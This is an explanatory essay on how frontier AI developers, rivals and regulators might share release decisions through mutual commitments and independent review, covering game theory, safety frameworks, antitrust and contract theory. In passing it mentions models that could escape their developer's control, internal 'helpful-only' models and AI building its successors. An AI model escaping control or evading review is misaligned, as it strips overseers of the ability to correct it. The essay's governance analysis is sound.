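# How AI developers and regulators can share decisions on safety and deployment: mutual commitments and independent review

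## What is being decided, and who are the parties?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the category as systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, while lawmakers more often define it by the computing power used in training. Only a handful of companies, called frontier developers, train such models. Each time a developer finishes a model, it has to decide whether to deploy it immediately or hold it back while its staff look for dangers and reduce them. Deployment means putting a model to use, whether the users are paying customers or the developer's own engineers.

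Rival developers, governments and the public all have a stake in that decision, but the developer makes it largely alone, and much of the evidence comes from its own tests. In November 2026, Kumari found in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still took place inside the companies that build the models.

### A finished model and two close rivals

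Suppose a developer has finished a model that is very good at finding flaws in software, which helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. The safeguards against misuse stop most attempts, but testers have found a way around them, which the engineers think they could fix in six more weeks. Two rivals have almost finished building models of about the same strength. A government regulator is responsible for public safety but has never seen the model, and knows less about it than the rivals, who have built something similar.

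Delay costs the developer money and can weaken its position against competitors. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, more than 80 per cent of a recent quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A six-week delay takes up nearly a quarter of that period. Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes regardless of sales. When it put off training its next model by at least six weeks, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay "substantial", because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, as the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's shares closed almost 16 per cent higher that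 day, but index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close, as a critic points out in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, so the rise is weak evidence that delay costs the company little.

Delay also harms people outside the company, who go without whatever the model would have done for them. In the simple case, they would have used it to repair their software. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, has larger benefits in mind, in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. But when two rivals are close behind, a customer can buy from one of them instead. The developer then loses the whole sale, while the customer loses only the difference between two similar products. So delay looks more harmful from inside the company than from outside. It may also improve safety less than it seems to, if a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards during the same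 six weeks.

Most of the harm from early release falls on people other than the developer. If attackers use the way around the safeguards, the victims are the owners of the systems they break into, who had no part in the decision. The developer bears some of the damage through lawsuits and lost reputation, and its rivals may bear some as well. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. This shared risk gives each developer a selfish reason to care how carefully the others behave.

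A developer that considered only its own gains and losses would therefore tend to release too early. Not all developers do this, and the law does not always allow it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. But this duty leaves the company's directors to decide how much weight to give each, and a rival or regulator that disagrees has no obvious way to object.

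The regulator is poorly placed to choose them instead. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, observe that outsiders see frontier models only at the company's discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, and that the people able to test such models well increasingly work in the private sector. Asking developers to publish more would help only up to a point. Brundage and colleagues argue that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and that interpreting them takes expertise. With today's information, a regulator would be guessing whether it ordered the six-week delay or allowed the release to go ahead.

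### The same question inside the company

A developer can use a model internally without releasing it to customers. *Internal deployment* is the use of an AI system within the company that developed it, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that the most advanced systems will be deployed this way first. Competition may strengthen this tendency, since a developer can decide that a model is worth more as a private research tool than as a product.

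Internal use can be riskier than release in some respects. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how companies often let their researchers work with "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. An internal research system may also be able to run code on the company's servers and alter its working systems, which a public chatbot cannot do. In the simple case, then, a less guarded version of the model could be helping to build its successor during the six weeks the public waits.

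Outsiders are also less likely to notice faults in a model used only inside a company, whereas customers and journalists find faults in a released model within days. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that one US federal bill would let officials demand code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would already have to know which company to investigate, because purely internal systems produce no external signals.

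Developers sell models that they also use internally for tasks such as AI research, safety testing and maintaining the company's core systems, which *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) calls privileged tasks. A rule that covered only models kept wholly in-house would miss these uses. Amodei now wants developers to assess risks before each training run, before internal use and before commercial release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). At each of these points, the developer must choose whether to go ahead or wait until it knows more.

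The choice became pressing in 2026 partly because the pace of development left less time to make it. WPXI reported that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI itself. Governments had also begun to intervene without a settled procedure. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described two occasions that summer on which Washington restricted or delayed access to frontier models, and called the result "improvised regulation". The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had by then all asked in writing for outside testing before release. Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.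 In early December, federal efforts included the voluntary White House Accord, whose signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026), and bills such as the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

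### An arrangement in three parts

One way to share the decision starts with commitments from both parties. A commitment is a stated promise to act in a certain way, whether or not a law or contract enforces it. Developers put many of theirs in a safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangers the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a given level of danger. A regulator can also commit, for example, to finish a review by a fixed date or to keep trade secrets confidential.

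In the second part, the other parties accept those commitments as good enough to rely on, without insisting that they match their own. In the simple case, one rival might have outside specialists test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, while the other uses its own staff and keeps its models under tighter security. The regulator works from the frameworks the companies have written rather than starting with its own rulebook. Accepting another party's commitments does not imply that they are the best possible rules, and it does not excuse anyone who breaks them.

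The third part is needed because no set of promises settles every case. Suppose the developer's framework requires "adequate" safeguards before release, and its safeguards stop most attempts but have one known hole. The developer, its rivals and the regulator each have reasons to disagree about whether that is adequate. So they leave the question to a review body, meaning any organisation outside the developer's management that judges whether a decision to deploy or a set of safeguards is adequate. The review body might find that the developer can release the model now, should wait the six weeks, or can give it to a small group of vetted customers in the meantime.

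The review body needs facts to reach a finding, and two kinds of specialist can supply them. An evaluator tests the model or its safeguards directly, in this case by trying to exploit the hole. An auditor checks whether the developer has followed stated rules or controls, mostly by reading records and interviewing staff. Usage varies, and Brundage and colleagues use "auditing" for both jobs. One organisation may do both and also act as the review body.

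Even with good facts, a review body's finding will be a judgement. Nguyen and colleagues state that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. They note that models reach the top of the scale on standard tests, published results omit their uncertainty, and a certificate may not hold if the system changes the next day. A review body can still be useful, but it can't measure safety the way an inspector measures the pressure in a boiler.

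### Four powers

How much a finding matters depends on what the review body can do with it. The weakest power is to *advise*. The body tells the developer privately that the six weeks are worth taking, and the developer may release the model anyway.

A body that can *publish* can share its findings beyond the developer. The developer remains free to release its system, but customers, insurers and investors can act on the findings, and rivals can see whether the developer is keeping its promises. However, publishing full details of an unfixed vulnerability would help attackers. Brundage and colleagues propose giving complete reports to company boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and a summary or redacted version to outsiders.

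The power to *attach conditions* suits the simple case best. The body could allow release only to vetted customers, or require close monitoring until the engineers have fixed the vulnerability. To enforce such conditions, it needs leverage over the developer, such as a contract, a statute or the threat of harsher measures.

The power at issue is usually the power to *block*, meaning the power to forbid release or use altogether. Proposals differ on who should hold it and when. According to Axios's summary of three chief executives' plans, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can stop a release from the day the agency starts work, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would begin with voluntary reviews that could later become a condition of selling in the United States. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international forum that certifies countries and companies and uses access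 to models and markets as leverage.

A single process can also divide the powers among several bodies. Under the draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress, as CNA describes it, independent evaluators would report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, the department could then go to court, and only a federal judge could suspend the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A known flaw in otherwise decent safeguards might well fall short of that threshold, so a power to block in extreme cases can leave the ordinary case, the one about six weeks, unchanged.

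Giving a body more power over developers has a drawback, because developers then gain more by influencing it. Axios reports that critics fear the largest companies, which already have the lawyers and technical staff for a complicated process, would end up with rules that suit them and shut out smaller competitors.

### Compliance and adequacy

When people say that a developer "passed" a review, they may mean that it did what its own framework committed it to do (compliance), or that the framework, if followed, would keep the danger acceptably low (adequacy). *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes the two. It covers outside reviews of whether a company adheres to its framework and leaves the framework's adequacy to other kinds of review.

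A developer can comply with an inadequate framework, or breach a strict one without causing harm. Suppose the framework in the simple case requires a particular misuse test, and the model passes it. An auditor would find full compliance, but the framework would still be inadequate if the test didn't cover the route that the testers later found. Conversely, a developer with very strict rules might skip a test in a hurry and release a model that harms nobody. That is a breach and a reason to trust the developer less, even though the model was safe enough.

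Reviewing compliance alone also gives companies an incentive to promise less, because doing so improves their record and an auditor who only checks whether they kept their promises cannot object. The blogger thezvi argues similarly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers can game mandatory risk reports unless someone decides what the reports must contain and whether they are good enough. He cites Anthropic as an example, because it wrote one framework to satisfy a Californian law and keeps another as its own policy. Having two documents doesn't necessarily show bad faith, but a regulator could confirm compliance with one and learn little about the other.

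Anthropic's six-week delay involves both questions. Tech Trenches objects that only the company's own documents record the original and new start dates, and that only the company decides when the safety work is finished. An auditor with access to the records could address the first complaint fairly easily. The second is about whether the work is adequate, which records can't settle because someone has to supply a standard from outside.

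Mutual acceptance makes it harder to judge whether commitments are adequate. Developers who accept each other's commitments as sufficient have in effect given a provisional answer, and they are not neutral judges, because weaker commitments would be easier for all of them to keep.

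## Why would rival developers accept each other's commitments?

A developer that accepts a rival's commitments holds back its own model because it expects the rival to do the same. If the rival releases anyway, the developer loses sales for little benefit. Whether that risk is worth taking depends mostly on how much the rival can gain by breaking its word and how much it can expect to lose if other developers notice.

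### The incentive to release first

In this example, the developer with the known hole in its safeguards has a single rival in the same position. Each can wait six weeks or release now. The table shows invented profits for the two developers, A and B, in billions of dollars, relative to what each would earn if both waited.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: +2 |
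| A releases now | A: +2, B: −3 | A: −1, B: −1 |

If B waits, A earns $2 billion more by releasing than by waiting. If B releases, A loses $3 billion by waiting but only $1 billion by releasing too. So A does better by releasing, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both release, and the industry-wide backlash that follows leaves each $1 billion worse off than if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table doesn't include losses to anyone other than A and B.

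*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions for cooperation. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust each other, gain a lot from joint cooperation, lose little by cooperating alone (the −3 in the table), gain little by not cooperating when others do (the +2), and suffer badly if nobody cooperates (the −1). If that last loss grew to $4 billion for each company, A would rather wait alone, at −3, than release early as well. An executive who expects a joint early release to be disastrous therefore has less need of a rival's promise to wait than one who expects a modest loss.

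*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme race, in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins permanently. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and a disaster is more likely if the winner has kept less safety. Extra teams and greater enmity between them can both raise the danger. Surprisingly, information about capabilities can raise it too, because a team that knows it is slightly behind also knows that reducing safety might put it ahead.

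Information about conduct is useful, at least when companies deal with each other repeatedly, because it lets each check that the others are keeping their promises. Anyone who reviews several developers should therefore be careful what they pass on. Telling developer A that developer B has run its misuse tests may help A to wait, but A may hurry if it learns that B is two weeks behind.

### When a conditional commitment holds

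Suppose the two companies expect to release many models, and each promises to wait for as long as the other does. This is a conditional commitment. A can still collect its $2 billion by releasing early, but B may find out, and A then loses something. Write G for the gain from early release, p for the probability of detection and L for the loss that follows detection. Breaking the promise brings in G and costs p × L on average, so the commitment holds when

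G < p × L.

If A gains $2 billion by breaking its promise and the penalty is $5 billion, p has to exceed 40 per cent for A to do better by keeping it. The average penalty is $1.5 billion when p is 30 per cent, which is less than the gain, and $2.5 billion when p is 50 per cent, which is more.

L is the hardest part to estimate. In the table, B can punish A only by ceasing to wait as well. Each later release then brings A −1 instead of 0, so a loss of $5 billion takes five releases. If A doubts that there will be so many, its expected loss is smaller. Suppose A thinks that after each release there is a 60 per cent chance of another one worth cooperating over. Its expected loss is then 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + …, or $1.5 billion. That is less than the $2 billion gain, so A would break its promise even if B were certain to catch it. With certain detection, A would keep its promise only if the chance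 of another such release exceeded two-thirds.

B's threat to release early if A does is credible, because that would be B's best reply. But B would be punishing A by releasing a less safe model, and much of the harm would fall on the public. B might also accuse A wrongly, and then both would release early although neither had cheated. A penalty from a customer, a court or a regulator would punish A without B having to release a less safe model, and a trusted investigator could reduce the risk of a wrong accusation.

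### Do the assumptions hold for AI?

Frontier developers release several models a year, so they usually have plenty of future dealings to protect. But mutual commitments are likely to be weakest when the stakes are highest, as with a model that could leave rivals permanently behind. Amodei said in November 2026 that AI systems could become able to build their own successors "in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. A company that believed its next model would do this might expect that no one could punish it later, and the gain from moving first would be far above $2 billion.

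The small number of leading developers helps somewhat, because two companies can watch each other more easily than ten can. Alberto claims in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now dominate progress at the frontier. However, any developer outside the arrangement can take customers from members that wait, and its incentive to do so grows as more of its competitors join.

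How easily a broken promise can be detected depends on what the companies promised. Everyone can see a public release date, so for a promise about dates, detection would easily exceed the 40 per cent mark. A promise to run certain tests first, or to keep a new model away from the company's own researchers, is much harder to check from outside.

Companies may also benefit from keeping their promises, which lowers the net value of G. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports, without giving figures, that those companies soon take an interest in the practice. thezvi likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite whatever it wants to hear, leading rivals to overestimate how much the practice matters. He also objects that a company racing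 to stay ahead encourages the others to race.

### The conditional clauses that companies have written

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, used to contain a promise that did not depend on what its rivals did. In version 2.2 (2025), the company still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

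Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It replaced the old promise with three commitments that depend on its competitors:

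- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it can.
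- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these would require the six-week delay in the simple case, because the developer has two close rivals and so no clear lead. It doesn't have to delay unless it has strong evidence that both rivals have good safeguards. The commitments to delay also cover only "highly capable" models, which in February 2026 meant, roughly, models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from July 2026, keeps the three commitments and adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but rivals can't rely on that as they could on a promise.

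OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly admit that it is making an adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism at the time.

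The two clauses differ in what each company must do when it doesn't know how its rivals are behaving. OpenAI keeps its normal requirements until it has confirmed that a rival has behaved badly, while Anthropic has no obligation to make a matching delay until it has strong evidence that its rivals are behaving well. Since developers usually know little about each other's safeguards, OpenAI's default seems safer. However, OpenAI's clause is meant to let it lower its safeguards, whereas Anthropic's clauses can only raise them.

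The best argument for conditional clauses is that a company might actually keep them. A pledge to stop alone becomes less believable as the company stands to lose more by stopping, and rivals gain little from a pledge they expect it to break. Conditional clauses can also reward good conduct. Under Anthropic's matching commitment, competitors that demonstrate strong safeguards can oblige Anthropic to match them or wait, which benefits those competitors financially.

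The case against conditional commitments is that one careless competitor releases everyone else from the commitment, and each company decides for itself whether the condition has been met. If two developers had clauses like OpenAI's and each believed the other's safeguards were worse, both could lower their own in good conscience. Anthropic's change of policy may also have damaged trust in such promises generally. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

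Anthropic's experience suggests that L can be small when it consists only of lost reputation. Nine months after dropping its pledge, the company had what The Straits Times called a record-breaking stock market debut. Anthropic had changed its policy openly and explained why, which is different from being caught cheating. Still, the debut would not reassure a rival that breaking a promise does a company much harm.

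A review body could help with both clauses by judging whether a rival's safeguards are comparable and whether its arguments are strong. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether its conditions apply.

### Different frameworks or identical rules

Developers could make breaches easier to see by adopting identical rules. If two developers promise the same test with the same pass mark, each can tell fairly quickly whether the other has complied. But they would have to negotiate the rule first, and if the test missed the route that attackers use, both companies would have the same gap. The rule might also become outdated. Anthropic found that listing specific controls for future models was "overly rigid" and now prefers to set out what a developer should be able to argue about its risks.

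If developers accept each other's different frameworks, they don't have to negotiate identical rules, and each can use the methods it is good at. But different frameworks also make cheating easier to hide. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' overall risk reduction only "as far as we can tell", and admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Identical rules give a higher p in the formula, but developers who use them are more likely to share the same blind spot.

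A sensible compromise is probably to agree on the result and let each developer choose how to achieve it. Anthropic takes this approach in its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more dangerous, but leaves much of the method to the developer. Anthropic also gives a practical reason for mutual acceptance at the highest capability levels. Developers inside a credible safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights, so each could plan its security around fewer potential attackers.

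### Amodei's three steps, and who matched them

According to Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية*, senior staff at several leading developers signed a public letter in July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", acknowledging that competition put severe pressure on developers not to slow down alone. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed three steps. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing, employee-like access who check whether the company follows its own safety practices. Second, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted companies to have time to make models safe, and said this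 did not mean halting training.

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other developers. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, endorsed Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's general call to slow down but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would be a much narrower restriction, because companies could still use those capabilities internally. Demis Hassabis also expressed support. So OpenAI agreed to match the step that a company can take alone, while the two steps that require coordination received general approval.

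Embedded evaluators make it more likely that a developer who breaks a commitment will be caught. They do little to reduce what the developer gains by breaking it, and they increase what it loses only if somebody acts on their findings. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about the pace of development, which seems right. However, thezvi reports that the companies have not yet given evaluators the full access they promised.

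Coordination between companies soon met political opposition. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, as Alberto recounts, and the Chinese response was hostile. Washington later set up an incident hotline with Beijing, which Amodei welcomed. In his second essay, he proposed legislation that would bind every frontier developer, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers that hopelessly short. It probably is too short as a safety measure, and rivals can learn little from it about how much Anthropic would sacrifice. But it does give them a specific promise that an embedded evaluator could check.

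### When an agreement to delay breaks competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not apply to a company that decides on its own to slow down. But if competitors agree to slow down, a court could view that as an agreement to restrict output, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains.

The outcome then depends largely on which test the court applies. It treats a "naked" restriction, one with no purpose except to limit competition, as illegal *per se*, without asking about its effects. Holland & Knight, a law firm, doubts that any safety justification could make such an agreement legal. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the *rule of reason* and weighs its benefits to competition against its harms. Even then, the court may give safety less weight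 than a layperson would expect. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had defended its ban on competitive bidding as a way to protect the public.

The antitrust risk of an agreement depends on its wording and structure. Companies that jointly fund safety research but set their own timetables run a much lower risk than companies that promise to slow down together. Agreements to limit computing power, training runs or the use of AI to improve AI would each raise separate antitrust questions. Embedding evaluators in a company requires no agreement between competitors.

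A conditional commitment such as "We will wait if you wait" works because the other company can respond to it, but for the same reason it looks like an offer that a rival can accept. Four paying subscribers made a similar argument when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on 18 September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The complaint relies on the executives' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement, and public support for a proposal falls short of a binding deal.

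Existing antitrust exemptions help only a little. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures some protection, but a promise to hold back a finished model is hard to describe as joint research. Congress could pass a specific exemption. Amodei asked only for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which the government would either mediate or permit. A law that imposed the same delay on every frontier developer would remove the need for an agreement. Until one of these exists, the safest course in the United States is for each developer to publish its own framework, decide its own dates and let an outside body check its conduct.

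### The cartel objection

Even a lawful arrangement might serve the companies that designed it. Aidan Gomez heads Cohere, a smaller developer that sells AI systems to banks and defence ministries. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, he called the plan "a cartel by any other name". In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, he accepts that AI needs guardrails and asks who should write them. His main precedent is the credit rating industry. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms as recognised rating organisations without publishing criteria for how others could qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and the companies whose bonds they rated paid them. They later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis.

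Gomez and Amodei both have a commercial interest here. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition pushes companies towards recklessness but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. A delay that keeps companies in their current positions benefits the leader.

Amodei's published positions answer part of the charge. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, quotes him as preferring regulation of all US frontier companies to a private pact, because regulation would also cover firms unwilling to cooperate. He has also written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work.

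This addresses reasonably well the fear that a few executives would privately set everyone's rules. It addresses the comparison with rating agencies less well, because a government regulator designated those agencies and kept competitors out. Exempting small companies helps a newcomer only until it reaches the frontier, which is when it starts to threaten the incumbents.

A cartel and a genuine safety pact would both leave customers with fewer new models for a while, so the terms of the agreement are a better way to tell them apart. A delay is easier to defend if it ends once an outsider has confirmed the fix than if it ends when the members choose. An agreement about prices or customers would have no safety purpose. Newcomers should also be able to join with their own safety frameworks if they can show that these work, without having to adopt rules written by the companies they are trying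 to overtake.

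## Why leave the exact balance to a review body?

Developers and regulators need a review body because they can't write down in advance what every future model must achieve before release. In the simple case, they would have to settle, before the model existed, whether safeguards with one known hole are good enough, how long the developer may take to close the hole, and what changes if a rival releases first.

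### Agreements with gaps

Economists call an agreement that doesn't cover every possible event an *incomplete contract*. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Moore and Hart, 1988) points out that the parties may be unable to describe future events in enough detail for a court to verify later which events occurred. A term like "adequate safeguards" has this problem, because two competent engineers can read the same test results and disagree about whether the safeguards are adequate.

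Someone still has to decide what happens in situations the contract doesn't cover. In *The costs and benefits of ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else and belong to the owner. A developer owns its model, so it decides anything its commitments leave out.

Private prisons show how an owner can use that freedom. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) reports that US prison contracts cover food, hygiene and health care in some detail but leave large gaps on the quality of staff. A prison company can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaking its contract. Similarly, a developer that has promised to run a misuse test could keep its promise by giving the job to two junior testers for a weekend, who would probably miss the hole.

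Giving the residual rights to the regulator would cause different problems. Hart describes a power plant that buys the coal mine next door. The mine's manager then has less reason to think of better ways to run it, because the new owner can veto her ideas or take some of the profit from them. A developer might likewise put less effort into new kinds of safeguard if a regulator could ignore them. The regulator would probably be too cautious, since the public is more likely to blame it for an accident than for a delay. With a review body, neither party decides the open questions. This arrangement goes beyond Grossman and Hart's theory, which explains why one firm buys another.

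Moore and Hart also consider contracts with a built-in procedure for revising the terms. They find that such procedures are severely limited because the parties can always agree to replace the contract. Suppose two rival developers agree that a reviewer will decide whether each has to wait. If both would rather release, they can agree to drop the reviewer, and the public has no say. A review body that rests only on an agreement between developers is therefore weakest when they all want to release.

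Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the whole theory in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. They argued that parties don't need to describe future events if they can forecast their own possible gains and losses and commit not to renegotiate. A well-designed contract can then make them tell the truth when the time comes. Hart explains how this would work at the coal mine. Suppose the manager says a load of coal costs her $10 to produce, and the power plant challenges her, claiming it costs $6. She pays a large fine to a third party and then receives an offer of $8 for the load. If her real cost is $6, she gains by accepting, which proves she lied, and the plant collects the fine. If her real cost is $10, she refuses, and the plant pays a fine of the same size. Both sides can foresee all this, so the manager tells the truth from the start and the plant has no reason to challenge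 her.

VoxEU describes this argument as the reason Hart turned away from the theory that made him famous. Hart says he knows of no real contract that uses such a mechanism, and he concludes that people are not fully rational. The mechanism would be even harder to use for AI. It works at the mine because the manager knows her costs and reveals them by agreeing or refusing to sell. A developer willing to release a model reveals what the release is worth to it, but little about the danger to everyone else. The developer may not know that danger either, so somebody has to investigate it.

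### Rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes a *rule*, whose content is set before anyone acts, from a *standard*, whose content is set afterwards by whoever judges the case. For example, "Do not release a model that scores above 60 per cent on this test" is a rule, and "Do not release a model without adequate safeguards" is a standard.

Writing a good rule is worth the work if it will govern many similar cases, as a speed limit governs millions of journeys. But frontier models are few, and each may differ from the last in ways that affect its safety. By the time officials had seen enough releases to write a detailed rule, developers would probably have stopped building the models it described.

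The usual drawback of a standard is that a judge applies it only after the harm has happened. Review before release largely avoids this, because the reviewer decides after the developer has built the model but before customers use it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require independent audits, uses both methods. Its rule is that it covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Its standard for the largest developers is that their safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Private reviewers licensed by the government would assess whether the safeguards meet this standard. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law, so that oversight can adapt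 as models change.

### How a computing threshold goes out of date

Suppose a developer needs 10^26 operations today to train a model with a dangerous level of skill at breaking into computers. Researchers disagree about how quickly training methods improve, but one estimate among several is that they become three times as efficient each year. After *t* years, the same skill would then require

10^26 / 3^*t* operations.

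That is about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. A company could then train an equally dangerous model with a ninth of the computing power, and the rule would not cover it. If efficiency only doubled each year, the figure after two years would be 2.5 × 10^25, and the rule would not cover that either.

The best models will probably stay above the threshold, because leading developers keep using more computing power. The models that fall below it would be cheaper ones that are as capable as the best models of two years earlier. Those may worry people less if defenders have used the two years to repair their software. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer because better models exist. The threshold may also cover a harmless model if a company uses a great deal of computing power badly.

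As introduced, the FRONTIER Act lets the regulator raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The bill requires the regulator to consider more efficient algorithms, which are mostly a reason to lower the threshold, yet the review required every two years covers only whether an increase is warranted. The drafters may have wanted to prevent an official from extending the law to smaller companies without a vote in Congress. State laws don't make up for this, because recent ones use the same figure of 10^26, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out in its comparison with an earlier federal draft.

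A review body that could call in models below the threshold would close some of this gap, provided it knew they existed. A fixed number is still useful because companies can know in advance whether they have to report, but it works better as a trigger for review than as a final boundary.

### Why a sincere promise may not last

A promise can also fail even when everyone foresaw what would happen. In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a problem called *time inconsistency*, in which the plan that is best today is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. For example, a government might announce that it will keep inflation low. Once employers and unions have agreed wages on that basis, a little extra inflation would raise employment, so the government has a reason to break its promise. Workers expect this and ask for higher wages from the start, so the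 country gets the extra inflation without the extra jobs.

A developer can face the same problem even if it has no rivals. Suppose that, before training a model, it promises to hold the model back if testers find a serious hole. The promise is worth $2 billion to the company because it reassures customers and persuades regulators not to impose stricter rules. The company puts the chance of a hole at one in four and the cost of waiting at $3 billion, so the promise has an expected cost of $0.75 billion. Since that is less than the promise is worth, the company makes it sincerely.

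Then the developer spends the money on training, and the testers find a flaw. By now it has had most of the benefit of its promise, and waiting will cost the full $3 billion. Unless it would lose more than that in trust, it does better to release the model. Its fixed bills for chips and servers add to the pressure to release. If customers and regulators expect this, they won't believe the promise, and the developer loses the $2 billion as well. It could therefore gain by giving the decision to someone who won't face the same temptation.

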